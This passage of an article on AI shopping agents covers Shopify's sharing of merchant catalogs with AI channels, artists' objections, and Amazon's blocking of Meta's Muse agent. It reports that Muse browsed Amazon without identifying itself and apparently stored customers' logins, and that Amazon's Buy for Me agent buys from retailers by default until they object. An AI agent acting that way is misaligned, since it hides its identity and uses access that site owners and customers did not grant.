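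Another user, PaulNewton, agreed with the complaint but thought an opt-out would achieve little because crawlers would keep copying the public website. He rejected the comparison with search engines, arguing that they refer to a page and send people to it, whereas AI companies take the whole work to make substitutes for it. He suggested blocking crawlers, filing copyright takedown notices, contacting politicians or closing the store.

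Shopping Cart Mover points out that a takedown notice comes only after the copying, and that infringement is hard to prove when an AI has generated the image. It also calls closing a store impractical for an active business, which is fairly candid given that the company earns its money by moving stores between platforms.

The owner of Alternate Histories objected that, for an artist, choosing where to show and sell work is "pretty much your only weapon".

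Shopify argues that structured data saves shoppers from the outdated prices that assistants pick up by scraping web pages. That is a strong reply to a merchant who worries about mistakes, because if ChatGPT lists a $40 print at $25, the artist gets the angry email. But atmos-art wasn't complaining about wrong prices, and making the data accurate doesn't make it harder to copy.

PaulNewton's point about crawlers is a stronger defence of Shopify. If AI companies will copy an artist's website anyway, keeping her images out of the Catalog protects her less than she might hope, though it may still affect her rights. A merchant in an AI channel has licensed her images under Shopify's terms, so she might find it harder to object to a partner's use of them than someone whose work a crawler took without permission.

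A direct reply would be the promise missing from Shopify's terms, that no AI channel may train models on merchants' images without asking them.

### Merchants who welcomed AI channels

Some merchants like selling through AI, though the clearest endorsements aren't about Meta. In January, Victor Tam, who runs the luggage brand Monos, said AI shopping let the company "meet customers where they already are". He was talking about Google's services in a Shopify announcement, and Shopify had reason to quote a satisfied merchant. In the forum thread *ChatGPT is becoming a sales channel*, which also predates Muse, users welcomed Agentic Storefronts and discussed how to organise product data for assistants. It isn't clear how many of them are merchants and how many sell services to merchants.

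A motorcycle parts store called Garamoto gave more convincing evidence, because it had ChatGPT traffic to lose. In *Merchant present and ranking in Global Catalog* (2026), a post on Shopify's developer forum, the store reported about three months of healthy visits (3 to 11 a day) and orders from ChatGPT. On 25 July both almost stopped. A month later they had not recovered, although the store's other channels were healthy, its roughly 21,000 products were in the Catalog and it passed every readiness check in the admin. The store asked how to check whether OpenAI was still receiving its products.

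This merchant didn't object to the default and wanted to get back into the channel. Yet her case also supports critics who warn about dependence, because an AI company can stop sending customers for reasons a merchant cannot see, and Shopify's checks may still show no problem.

The warmest public comments about the Meta channel came from the companies behind it. Lütke said he was excited about the partnership, and Zuckerberg said it would make products easier to find and buy in Muse. Merchants have so far said little in public about orders from Muse.

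### Amazon's block

On 21 September, the day Lütke announced the partnership, Amazon began blocking Muse from its store. Muse users saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. McSaveney lists Amazon's reasons: Meta hadn't told it that Muse was coming, Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and Muse appeared to be storing customers' login details.

Neely, who advises businesses on technology and AI governance, adds in *Agentic commerce defaults* (24 September 2026) that Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse away and Meta had declined. Amazon could enforce its decision because it has the engineers to detect an agent and enough customers for Meta to notice the loss, while a shop that sells 400 pairs of boots a month has neither.

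Amazon also had a commercial reason. In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, published by the news site Semafor, Goswami (2026) wrote that retailers like Amazon want to keep human shoppers on their pages, where they can sell advertising and suggest extra purchases. The boot shop has no advertising business, but it could suggest socks to customers buying boots.

Amazon has said that outside agents should respect a company's decision about whether to take part, but Neely pointed out that Amazon doesn't follow this principle itself. Its Buy for Me agent buys from other retailers' websites by default, and retailers who object have to notice and then email Amazon. The Artisans Cooperative, a marketplace owned by craftspeople, published instructions for sending that email and quoted an artist who had opted out in December 2025 and was still angry about having had to ask. Shopify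 does better than Amazon here because its merchants can opt out in the admin and receive the orders themselves, as Aeolidia noted in comparing the two.

McSaveney said that every store owner is now on one side of the dispute over shopping agents, "whether they chose it or not". This also applies to the many independent businesses that sell through Amazon, as there is no sign that Amazon consulted them before it blocked Muse. Shopify merchants can turn off Meta's Catalog access once they know about it, but independent Amazon sellers who want orders from Muse have no setting to allow them.
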